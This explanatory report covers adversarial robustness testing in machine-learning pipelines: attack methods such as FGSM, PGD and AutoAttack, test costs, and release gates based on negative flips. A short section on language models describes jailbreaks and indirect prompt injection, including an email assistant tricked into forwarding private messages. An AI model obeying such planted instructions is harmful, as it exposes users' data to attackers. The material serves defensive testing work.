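# Continuous robustness testing in machine-learning pipelines, and defences chosen for the expected attack

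## Attacks, defences and pipelines that retrain their models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Its best-known finding is that a carefully chosen input can make an accurate model give a wrong answer, often through a change too small for a person to notice. In a robustness test, the tester attacks a model under stated rules and counts how often it still answers correctly.

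Operators retrain many models repeatedly, and each new version may resist attacks better or worse than the last, so a single robustness test may not be enough. Continuous robustness testing therefore runs attacks within the automated pipeline that produces the models. Operators who can anticipate the attack may also choose a defence to match it.

### The stages of a pipeline

A network intrusion detector is a classifier that uses a few measurements of each connection to label it malicious or benign. In this example, the detector's operator runs a pipeline, an automated sequence that prepares data, then trains, tests, deploys, monitors and retrains the model. Engineers call the practice of building such pipelines MLOps (machine learning operations). *MLOps* (Tabassam, 2023) and *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024) describe much the same stages.

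Data preparation turns raw traffic records into features, such as the duration of a connection, and stores them so that training and live service use the same definitions. Training fits the model's parameters to labelled records, and validation tests the model on records not used in training. The pipeline then registers the model, storing that version with its test results and a pointer to earlier versions. After deployment, the detector labels live traffic while monitoring checks for drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

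Tabassam lists five triggers for retraining: a request, a schedule, new data, a drop in performance, and a shift in the concept the model has to learn. The pipeline first checks the new data. If only the values have changed, it retrains the model and releases a new version. If the features no longer fit the old scheme, it stops and a data scientist takes over.

Bayram and Ahmed distinguish a pipeline's robustness, which is whether its predictions stay correct on noisy or hostile data, from its resilience, which is whether it recovers from a hardware failure or a software bug. A detector that recovers from a crash within seconds can still be easy to fool.

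Retraining moves the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs the model classifies as malicious from those it classifies as benign. Two versions of a model with the same accuracy on typical inputs can differ greatly in their resistance to attack, because accuracy depends on which side of the boundary those inputs fall, while resistance depends on how close the boundary is to each input and in which direction.

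### Threat models

A claim that the detector is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because a scientific claim must be falsifiable. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

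*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard vocabulary for attackers' goals. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to the deployed model to cause a wrong prediction. For example, an intruder reshapes malicious traffic until the detector lets it through. A poisoning attack interferes with training, for example through planted records, and a pipeline that retrains on live traffic gives attackers a new opportunity each time it retrains. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. Most robustness tests of classifiers concern evasion. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides evasion into untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which require a particular one. The distinction disappears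 when there are only two labels, as in the detector.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's architecture, parameters and training data, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box access covers everything between. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the real target. Testers still favour white-box attacks because they are the strongest and so, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), measure a defence most accurately.

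Tests usually express the attacker's capability as a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that they allow. For images, the budget usually lets each pixel value change by at most ε. Changes to network traffic are more constrained, because its features depend on one another and the altered connection must still work. Two studies reviewed by Vassilev and colleagues found that attacks designed for images produce infeasible traffic when applied unchanged.

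Real attackers may also ignore the budget that researchers assume. In a case from the same review, investigators examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

A threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing effort. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

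### Computing an attack

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $L(\theta,x,y)$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An evasion attack looks for the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $S$, that makes the loss as large as possible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a one-step approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

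$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether increasing each feature would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

For a linear model this is exact, and a small case can be done by hand. Suppose the detector uses two features on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of failed connection attempts $x_1$ and the connection's duration $x_2$, and raises an alarm when the score

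$$s = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$$

is positive. A malicious connection with $x=(0.7,\,0.4)$ scores $1.4-0.4-0.5=0.5$, so the detector catches it. The attacker wants a lower score, which means fewer failures and a longer connection. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ FGSM gives $x'=(0.5,\,0.6)$, the score becomes $1.0-0.6-0.5=-0.1$, and the intrusion passes. In general the attack lowers the score by $\varepsilon(|2|+|-1|)=3\varepsilon$, so any budget above $0.5/3\approx0.167$ is enough.

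That is a large change, because there are only two features to work with. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the effect adds up over features, so in an image with thousands of pixels, an invisible change to each pixel can shift the score substantially. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.25$.

Suppose the operator now retrains the model on new traffic, in which attacks hold their connections open longer, and the score becomes $s = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1.4$. The original connection scores 0.4 and still raises an alarm. The attack input saved from the last test, $(0.5,\,0.6)$, scores 0.2, so the new version passes that test. However, a fresh FGSM attack now shortens the connection and reaches $(0.5,\,0.2)$, which scores $-0.2$ and gets through. The budget needed has fallen to $0.4/3\approx0.133$, so the new version is easier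 to fool than the old one, even though it does better on the saved test.

In *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026) retrained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist attack, using a pipeline built on Kubeflow, an open-source platform for training and deploying models. They then tested it with FGSM at strength 0.20. The retrained model correctly classified 92.86% of attack inputs made from the old model and 88.57% of those made from the retrained model itself.

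### Stronger attacks and adversarial training

A single-step attack such as FGSM can miss the worst point within its budget because neural networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that an input and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

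Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point that has left the allowed set back into it. Testers usually start from a random point near $x$ and may restart several times, keeping the most damaging result.

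Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD for defence as well. They wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds the attack and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of examples using the model's current parameters, updates the parameters on the altered examples with their correct labels, and repeats.

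If we treat the score of the detector's first version as the input to a logistic model, one gradient step of size 0.2 on the attacked connection $(0.5,\,0.6)$ moves the weights from $(2,\,-1)$ to about $(2.05,\,-0.94)$ and the constant from $-0.5$ to about $-0.395$. The attacked connection now scores about $+0.07$, and the detector catches it. But the update also raises the score of every benign connection, so false alarms become more likely unless benign examples in the training data offset this increase. In a real network, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

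How well adversarial training protects a network depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. In support, they found that 100,000 random restarts of PGD per example ended at very similar losses, though the search could have missed a rare input with a much higher loss.

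### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack has tried to change the result. For a classifier $f_\theta$, $n$ test inputs and an attack $A$ that finds changes $\delta_i^A$ within $S$,

$$\mathrm{RA}_A(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^A)=y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The quantity of real interest replaces the attack's choice with the worst choice that exists:

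$$\mathrm{RA}^*(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}_A(\theta).$$

No attack can do more damage than the worst allowed change, so accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is. For the first detector with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the four ways of moving both features by the full budget give scores of 1.1, 0.7, 0.3 and $-0.1$. A tester who picked among them at random would find the detector correct three times in four, but an attacker who knows the weights would always choose the change that scores $-0.1$, which the detector gets wrong.

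The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show the same thing in a single trained network. Each row uses a different attack with the same budget of 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

| Attack | Model used to compute it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
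| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

Access to the network's own gradients usually helps the attacker. In one exception, the FGSM-trained model of Goodfellow and colleagues had 17.9% error on attack inputs computed from itself and 19.6% on inputs computed from the undefended model. The one-step attack on the trained model evidently missed some damaging changes that the older inputs contained. Old attack inputs are thus worth keeping in a test alongside fresh ones. Ensembles of stronger attacks give a tighter upper bound on accuracy under attack, but a lower bound requires a proof. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer, provides such a proof for some inputs and perturbation budgets.

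### Language models

Attacks on language models rarely have a clearly defined budget, because the attacker can write anything. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack in which the model's user tries to get round restrictions on its output, for instance to obtain instructions that the developer trained it to refuse to give. Prompt injection is possible because applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer, and the model receives both through one channel. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in a web page, document or email that the model will later read, and the victim is often the user. The danger is greater with agents, which are programs that let a model choose and carry out actions with tools. For example, an email assistant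 that reads a planted instruction might forward private messages to the attacker.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. A program, another model or a person grades whether each attempt succeeded. If the grading is correct, the measured rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

An attack's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or over repeated attempts. An attack that works in 5% of independent attempts has about a 64% chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of working at least once in 20. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve, and that a result describes a model "at a particular moment in time".

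### Adaptive attacks and adaptive defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. An adaptive defence changes, or is selected, according to the input, the observed attack or the forecast attack, while a static defence stays fixed after deployment. Whether an attack is adaptive does not depend on whether the defence is. For example, an adversarially trained network that nobody updates is a static defence, but running PGD on its gradients is an adaptive attack. A tester who only replays last month's attack inputs against a pipeline that retrains when it detects an attack is using a non-adaptive attack on an adaptive defence.

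Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that seemed sound under weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single study defeated with attacks designed for each. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, classes any test of a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and holds that such a test cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence. If the defence is adaptive, the attacker in the test must also know the rule by which it changes, since a real attacker may target that rule.

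## Where robustness tests run in the pipeline and what they measure

An operator can test a model at several points in the pipeline. Early tests need few resources and stop bad versions before they use much computing time. Later tests need more, but they examine the model in the form that attackers will encounter.

### From data checks to scheduled retests

The earliest tests run on new records before training. They compare each batch with the types, ranges and distributions the operator expects, and return a list of records or features to reject. They need no model, so they take little compute. Bayram and Ahmed note that anomalous records can indicate an attack as well as a faulty sensor, so these checks can stop crude poisoning. They miss poisoned records with ordinary values, and they cannot measure evasion, which requires a trained model.

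After training produces a candidate model, a short attack test runs one quick attack, such as 20-step PGD, on a fixed set of labelled inputs and measures robust accuracy. Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network to compute an answer and one backward pass to compute a gradient, so the test takes 40 passes per input. It catches gross faults, such as a wrong setting that made the retraining job skip adversarial training, but misses weaknesses that only a stronger attack would find.

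Before release, testers run the full attack suite on the candidate model. They measure its robust accuracy under each attack and its accuracy when an input counts as an error if any attack on it succeeds. They also save the altered inputs that caused errors. The test can require thousands of passes through the model per input. It identifies models that resist only one kind of attack, but it covers only the attacks and budgets that the testers included.

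In a shadow trial, the pipeline sends the candidate model a copy of live traffic and records its answers without acting on them. This takes one forward pass per request. The trial catches faults that tests on stored data can miss, such as a feature that the live service computes differently or a jump in false alarms. It is a poor test of resistance to attack because little of the traffic may be hostile and correct labels may arrive late or never.

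After release, scheduled retests run the full suite on the deployed version with recent inputs and newly published attacks. An unchanged model can do worse over time because attacks improve and its inputs drift. A retest uses as many resources as a release test but does not delay a release. It cannot reveal weaknesses to attacks outside the suite, and a new weakness may go undetected until the next retest.

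Existing MLOps systems cover only part of this sequence. Bayram and Ahmed recommend validating models on specially prepared data that contains outliers, missing values, drift or attacks, but the continuous-validation systems they review evaluate models by ordinary error or running time. One of these, by Li and Gui, first tests a new model on 20% of the data and accepts it only if its mean absolute error is below the current model's. It then checks the model's error on live data against a fixed threshold. Bayram and Ahmed also compared five MLOps platforms, including Amazon SageMaker and MLflow. They credited all five with built-in continuous validation but did not include attack testing in the comparison. Most of the platforms let developers add their own code, which is how they would usually add an attack test.

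### From threat model to test specification

A threat model becomes a test once the tester has fixed every setting that could change the result. The table gives two example specifications, one for an image classifier and one for the intrusion detector.

| Setting | Image classifier | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | All parameters | Whether each connection raised an alarm |
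| Attack | PGD | Random search |
| Perturbation budget | 8 steps per pixel on the 0–255 scale | Share of failed attempts down by up to 0.2, duration up by up to 0.2 |
| Steps | 20, each of size 2 | 200 per restart |
| Restarts | 1 | 5 |
| Query limit | None | 1,000 per connection |
| Random seed | 42 | 42 |
| Sample | 10,000 fixed test images | 1,000 fixed malicious connections |
| Metric | Robust accuracy | Share of connections still detected |

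The detector's sample contains only malicious connections because an intruder has no reason to disguise a harmless one. The operator measures false alarms separately, on benign traffic.

The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops making progress after a few iterations, so the specification should include the step size. It should also name the software library and its version. *AttackBench* (2024) lists the library beside each attack in its results, because several libraries may implement the same attack.

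Samples of about 1,000 inputs are common. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024 validation images. With 1,000 inputs and a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points either way, which matters when the operator compares model versions. Using the same inputs and random seed for every version removes some of the variation unrelated to the model.

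The test stage itself can be short:

```
function attack_stage(model, spec, saved_attacks):
    set_random_seed(spec.seed)
    inputs = load(spec.sample)
    standing = inputs that model classifies correctly
    for attack in [replay(saved_attacks)] + spec.attacks:  # cheapest first
        for x in copy(standing):
            x2 = attack(model, x, spec)
            if allowed(x, x2, spec) and model(x2) != label(x):
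                remove x from standing
                save(x2)
    robust_accuracy = size(standing) / size(inputs)
    store(model.version, spec.version, robust_accuracy)
```

The stage tries old attack inputs before computing new ones, and stops working on an input once any attack succeeds. The function `allowed` checks that the altered input is within the perturbation budget and, for data such as network traffic, that it could exist.

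### Keeping altered inputs possible

Because traffic features depend on one another, an attack that changes them separately can produce values that no real connection could have. Suppose a detector records 10 packets, 6,000 bytes in total and a mean packet size of 600 bytes. An attack that changes each feature by 10% might produce 11 packets, 5,400 bytes and a mean of 660. Eleven packets with that mean size would contain 7,260 bytes, so no intruder could send this connection.

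Bayram and Ahmed describe rules of this kind, called domain-based constraints, as a way to clean data. Domain experts specify the permitted types and ranges, such as that an age cannot be negative. An attack test also needs rules for how features relate to each other, which features the attacker controls, and in which direction each can change. For example, an intruder can pad a packet with extra bytes, but may not be able to shorten it without breaking the attack it carries.

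The test should apply these rules during the search. If it only discards impossible inputs at the end, the attack may have used all its steps on them, making the model look more robust than it is. Ignoring the rules altogether may make the model look weaker than it is.

The rules can also change which version of a model looks better. In the earlier example, fooling the first version of the detector took a budget of 0.167, while fooling the retrained version took only 0.133, because the attacker could now gain by shortening the connection. If the intruder cannot finish the task in less time, the attack on the first version still works, since it lengthens the connection. Against the retrained version, the intruder can only reduce the share of failed attempts. This lowers the score of 0.4 by twice the size of the change, so the budget needed rises to 0.2, making the retrained version harder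 to fool than the first.

### AutoAttack

A single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Croce and Hein traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with every setting fixed in advance.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. After halving the step, it continues from the best point found so far.

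One version of APGD maximises the cross-entropy, whose gradient sometimes vanishes. Suppose a classifier gives three classes raw scores, called logits, of 200, 50 and 0, and the class with 200 is correct. After conversion to probabilities, the class with 50 gets about $e^{-150}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD cannot move. Dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it lowers the correct class's probability to about 74% and makes the gradient nonzero again.

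The other version of APGD uses a loss that such rescaling does not affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-c}{h_1-h_3}.$$

Here $c$ is the score of the correct class, $w$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the loss is $-0.75$ both before and after the division. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

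Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's prediction, and also tries nine target classes. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that bring the input closer to being misclassified, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An input counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows robust accuracies, in percent, from Croce and Hein for four CIFAR-10 defences by the research groups of Mądry, Atzmon, Xiao and Pang, at a budget of about 8 brightness steps.

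| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

A tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 89.5% for Pang's model, when it was actually zero. FAB did not fool Xiao's model on any image, but random search cut its accuracy to 20.4%. The attacks also succeed on different images, so the four together lowered the accuracy of Xiao's model further than any one of them did alone. For 48 of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

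AutoAttack needs changes before it can test the intrusion detector, because its targeted DLR loss requires the scores of at least four classes and the detector has two. It also needs changes for models with random components. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them.

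*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. But Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and others have tried to improve on it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced their hand-made combination of attacks with one that an algorithm builds from the same components.

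Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles from attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each input. One run therefore estimates robust accuracy at every budget, or limit on the size of the change, whereas AutoAttack estimates it at one. Rankings depend on the budget, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places when the limit on the Euclidean size of the change varied. Accuracy also depends on how the change is measured. One classifier kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel could change slightly, but only 9.1% when the limit applied to the sum of all changes, which lets an attacker concentrate them on a few pixels.

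The algorithm builds an ensemble in steps. Each step either adds a new attack or gives more passes to one already included, whichever most improves the robustness estimate per pass. The ensembles were built on 17 models and tested on 13 others. At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models when the budget limited the Euclidean size of the change. With the more common limit on each pixel, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so they can overestimate the robustness of a model that hides its gradients. They are better used alongside AutoAttack than in place of it.

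### The cost of a test run

AutoAttack takes more computation on more robust models, because it stops working on an image once an attack has succeeded. Scionis and colleagues measured between 183 and 7,566 passes per input, depending on the model. For CIFAR-10 models, the number was roughly 200 plus 96 for each percentage point of robust accuracy.

The table applies this to 10,000 images, assuming one graphics processor (GPU) completes 10,000 passes a second. The real speed depends heavily on network size, but the ratios between the rows stay the same.

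| Test | Passes per image | Total passes | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, one start | 40 | 0.4 million | 40 seconds |
| AutoAttack, model with 51% robust accuracy | 5,074 | 51 million | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| Largest ensemble of Scionis and colleagues | 12,000 | 120 million | 3 hours 20 minutes |

If the pipeline trains 20 candidates a day and releases one, running AutoAttack on every candidate would take 28 hours, too long for one GPU to finish in a day. Running PGD on all 20 takes 13 minutes, and adding AutoAttack on the one chosen for release brings the daily total to about 98 minutes. The operator can then run the largest ensemble on the deployed model once a week. Alternatively, running AutoAttack on a fixed sample of 1,000 images takes about eight and a half minutes per candidate, or under three hours for all 20, but the sampling error is larger.

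Such a schedule works because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, which further attacks can lower but not raise. The tester can therefore reject a candidate that falls below the required level in a short test, but must still run longer tests on one that passes. Scionis and colleagues show this with two classifiers. At every budget size, the candidate had a lower robust accuracy after 4,000 passes per image than the established model had after 12,000, so the tester could reject the candidate after a third of the passes. This does not prove that the candidate is the weaker model, because a stronger attack might lower the established model's figure too.

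Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, proposes a screening test that needs even less compute. It measures how far apart the classes are in the features that the network computes from unaltered inputs. Talluri reports that screening takes 12 GPU-seconds per model and AutoAttack takes 360, and that their rankings of ten image classifiers have a rank correlation of 0.82. However, Talluri used the same ten models to calibrate the score's thresholds. The score may help to decide which models to test first, but it involves no attack, so it cannot show that any of them resists one.

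A companion check in *Auto-ART* is meant to detect models whose gradients mislead the attack, and it treats a large average gradient as the warning sign. Croce and Hein's example of a misleading gradient is one that vanishes, and a model with that problem would pass this check. Talluri combines the check with two other signals. One of them compares attacks with and without access to the gradients, and is more likely to catch the problem.

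### Retraining on the inputs that failed

Fuzzing is the automated search for inputs that make software fail. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the workflow that much of the research on fuzzing models uses to repair them. A fuzzer alters seed inputs until the model gets them wrong. The developer then adds the altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the original training data and retrains the model.

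Developers measure a neural network's robust accuracy on a separate validation set before and after retraining it on the inputs it failed on. Rerunning the failed inputs, as programmers do to confirm a repair in ordinary software, is misleading because the network may have memorised them. Developers can make the validation set with a different attack or fuzzer. Using different seed inputs for the retraining and validation sets is also sensible, since altered copies of one image may be nearly identical.

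A fuzzer can produce more failing inputs than retraining needs, so the developer has to choose among them. Some methods choose by the model's loss on each input, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments one such method did about as well as random choice. Their own fuzzer, Clover, adds small random changes to each failing input and averages the probability that the model gives to the same wrong label. In their illustration, two failing inputs get identical predictions, but the averages around them are 0.57 and 0.82. Clover prioritises the input with 0.82, on the reasoning that the model's mistake there extends to nearby inputs.

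Choosing inputs this way improved robustness by 11–18% more than choosing them at random from the same pool. The complete fuzzer's improvement was 48–100% larger than that of RobOT, an earlier fuzzer that relies on the loss. These percentages are relative differences between improvements, not percentage points of robust accuracy. The retraining results come from models that had only ordinary training. For adversarially trained models, Wang and colleagues compared the number and variety of failures each fuzzer found, but not the benefit of retraining on them. The gains are therefore less certain for an operator who already uses adversarial training.

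### General toolkits

Toolkits differ mainly in how much of this work they automate. According to Talluri, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) provides attacks and defences as building blocks, and Microsoft's Counterfit supports security assessments of machine-learning models. An operator who builds on ART therefore still has to supply the specification, schedule the tests and store the results. The public AutoAttack code automates one fixed test of image classifiers.

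Talluri's own framework, also called Auto-ART, is meant to cover the whole stage. It includes more than 50 attacks, screens models before the compute-heavy runs, compares the results with preset thresholds, and writes reports in SARIF, a format that software build systems can read. The only evidence of how well it works comes from Talluri.

A pipeline may depend on a toolkit for years, so the toolkit needs to be maintained. ART had reached at least version 1.20 when Talluri wrote, and researchers were still running AutoAttack in 2026. Auto-ART is the work of one independent researcher, so an operator who adopts it should be ready to maintain a copy. Upgrading any toolkit can also change an attack, which can change a model's measured robust accuracy even if the model is the same. After an upgrade, the operator should retest the deployed model before comparing a new candidate with it.

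## Deciding whether a retrained model may replace the current one

A release gate is a rule for deciding from test results whether the operator may deploy a new model version. The simplest gate compares the new model's robust accuracy with the current model's. This can miss a loss of protection, because even when the two scores are similar, the new model may fail under attack on inputs where the current one holds up.

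Suppose the operator of an image classifier runs the same attack on the old and new versions, using the same 1,000 images. The old version withstands the attack on 600 images and the new one on 585. The table groups the images by whether each version withstood the attack.

| | New model withstands the attack | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model withstands the attack | 555 | 45 | 600 |
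| Old model fails | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 585 | 415 | 1,000 |

The new model resists the attack on 30 images where the old model failed, but it fails on 45 that the old model protected, so robust accuracy has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points. If it had gained 45 images, robust accuracy would not have changed, but the 45 lost images would still be exposed. An attacker can exploit this by retrying failed targets after each release.

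### Negative flips on clean and attacked inputs

A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. For unaltered inputs, the negative flip rate of an update is

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\big].$$

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacked inputs. Their robustness negative flip rate is

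$$\mathrm{RNFR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_i')=y_i \text{ and } f_{\text{new}}(x_i'')\neq y_i\big],$$

where $x_i'$ comes from an attack on the old model and $x_i''$ from a separate attack on the new one. In the example it is 4.5%. The tester has to attack each model afresh, since saved attack inputs can miss new weaknesses.

The change in average accuracy equals the share of inputs the retrained model newly gets right minus the share it newly gets wrong. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) derive this for ordinary accuracy in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. The same arithmetic holds under attack, where 3.0% gained minus 4.5% lost gives the drop of 1.5 points, so neither share can be worked out from the average change alone.

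Some apparent flips may be measurement errors. If the attack missed a weakness in the old model but found the same weakness in the new one, the image counts as a loss even though the new model is no worse on it. The operator can estimate how often this happens by attacking the old model twice with different random seeds and counting the images on which the result changes.

### How often updates lose protection

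Angioni and colleagues treated every ordered pair of seven CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench as an update from one model to the other. They attacked 2,000 test images with 50 steps of APGD, using the DLR loss and a budget of 8 brightness steps. Even when the new model had the higher robust accuracy, the attack fooled it but not the old model on roughly 2% to 6% of the images.

In one of these updates, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%. Under the new model, 144 images gained protection, but 126 (6.30%) lost it. An operator who looked only at the average would have seen the small improvement and missed the losses.

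To reduce such losses, the researchers started from an older method for clean inputs, positive-congruent training. It adds a penalty when the new model's raw scores differ from the old model's, with extra weight on inputs that the old model classified correctly. Their own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), applies a similar penalty to attacked inputs. With $x'=x+\delta$, it solves

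$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\delta\in S}\Big[\gamma L(\theta,x',y)+\alpha D_{\text{src}}(x')+\beta\,\mathbf{1}[f_{\text{old}}(x')=y]\,D_{\text{old}}(x')\Big].$$

The term $D_{\text{src}}$ makes the model in training imitate a better existing model, from which training starts, on every input. It is half the squared distance between the two models' scores. $D_{\text{old}}$ is the same distance to the old model's scores, and it counts only where the old model answers the attacked input correctly. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1.

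The table shows one update, with all figures in percent. The "combined" row adds ordinary adversarial training to the positive-congruent method.

| Model | Error on clean images | Clean negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15.48 | – | 44.05 | – |
| New model, unchanged | 12.89 | 3.27 | 40.65 | 5.25 |
| New model, positive-congruent training | 5.35 | 1.12 | 84.05 | 40.35 |
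| New model, combined | 8.81 | 1.65 | 47.00 | 8.35 |
| New model, RCAT | 11.81 | 2.27 | 40.45 | 4.85 |

Positive-congruent training gave the best results on clean images but removed most of the model's resistance to attack. A gate based only on clean accuracy and clean negative flips would have selected the resulting model.

RCAT avoided that collapse, but its advantage over simply installing the new model was small. Across the ten updates that Angioni and colleagues report, it lowered the clean negative flip rate by an average of 1.00 percentage point and the robustness negative flip rate by an average of 0.18 points, or fewer than four images in 2,000. The robustness negative flip rate fell in seven updates but rose in three, so the operator still has to count the flips after using such a method.

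### Malware detectors and other models

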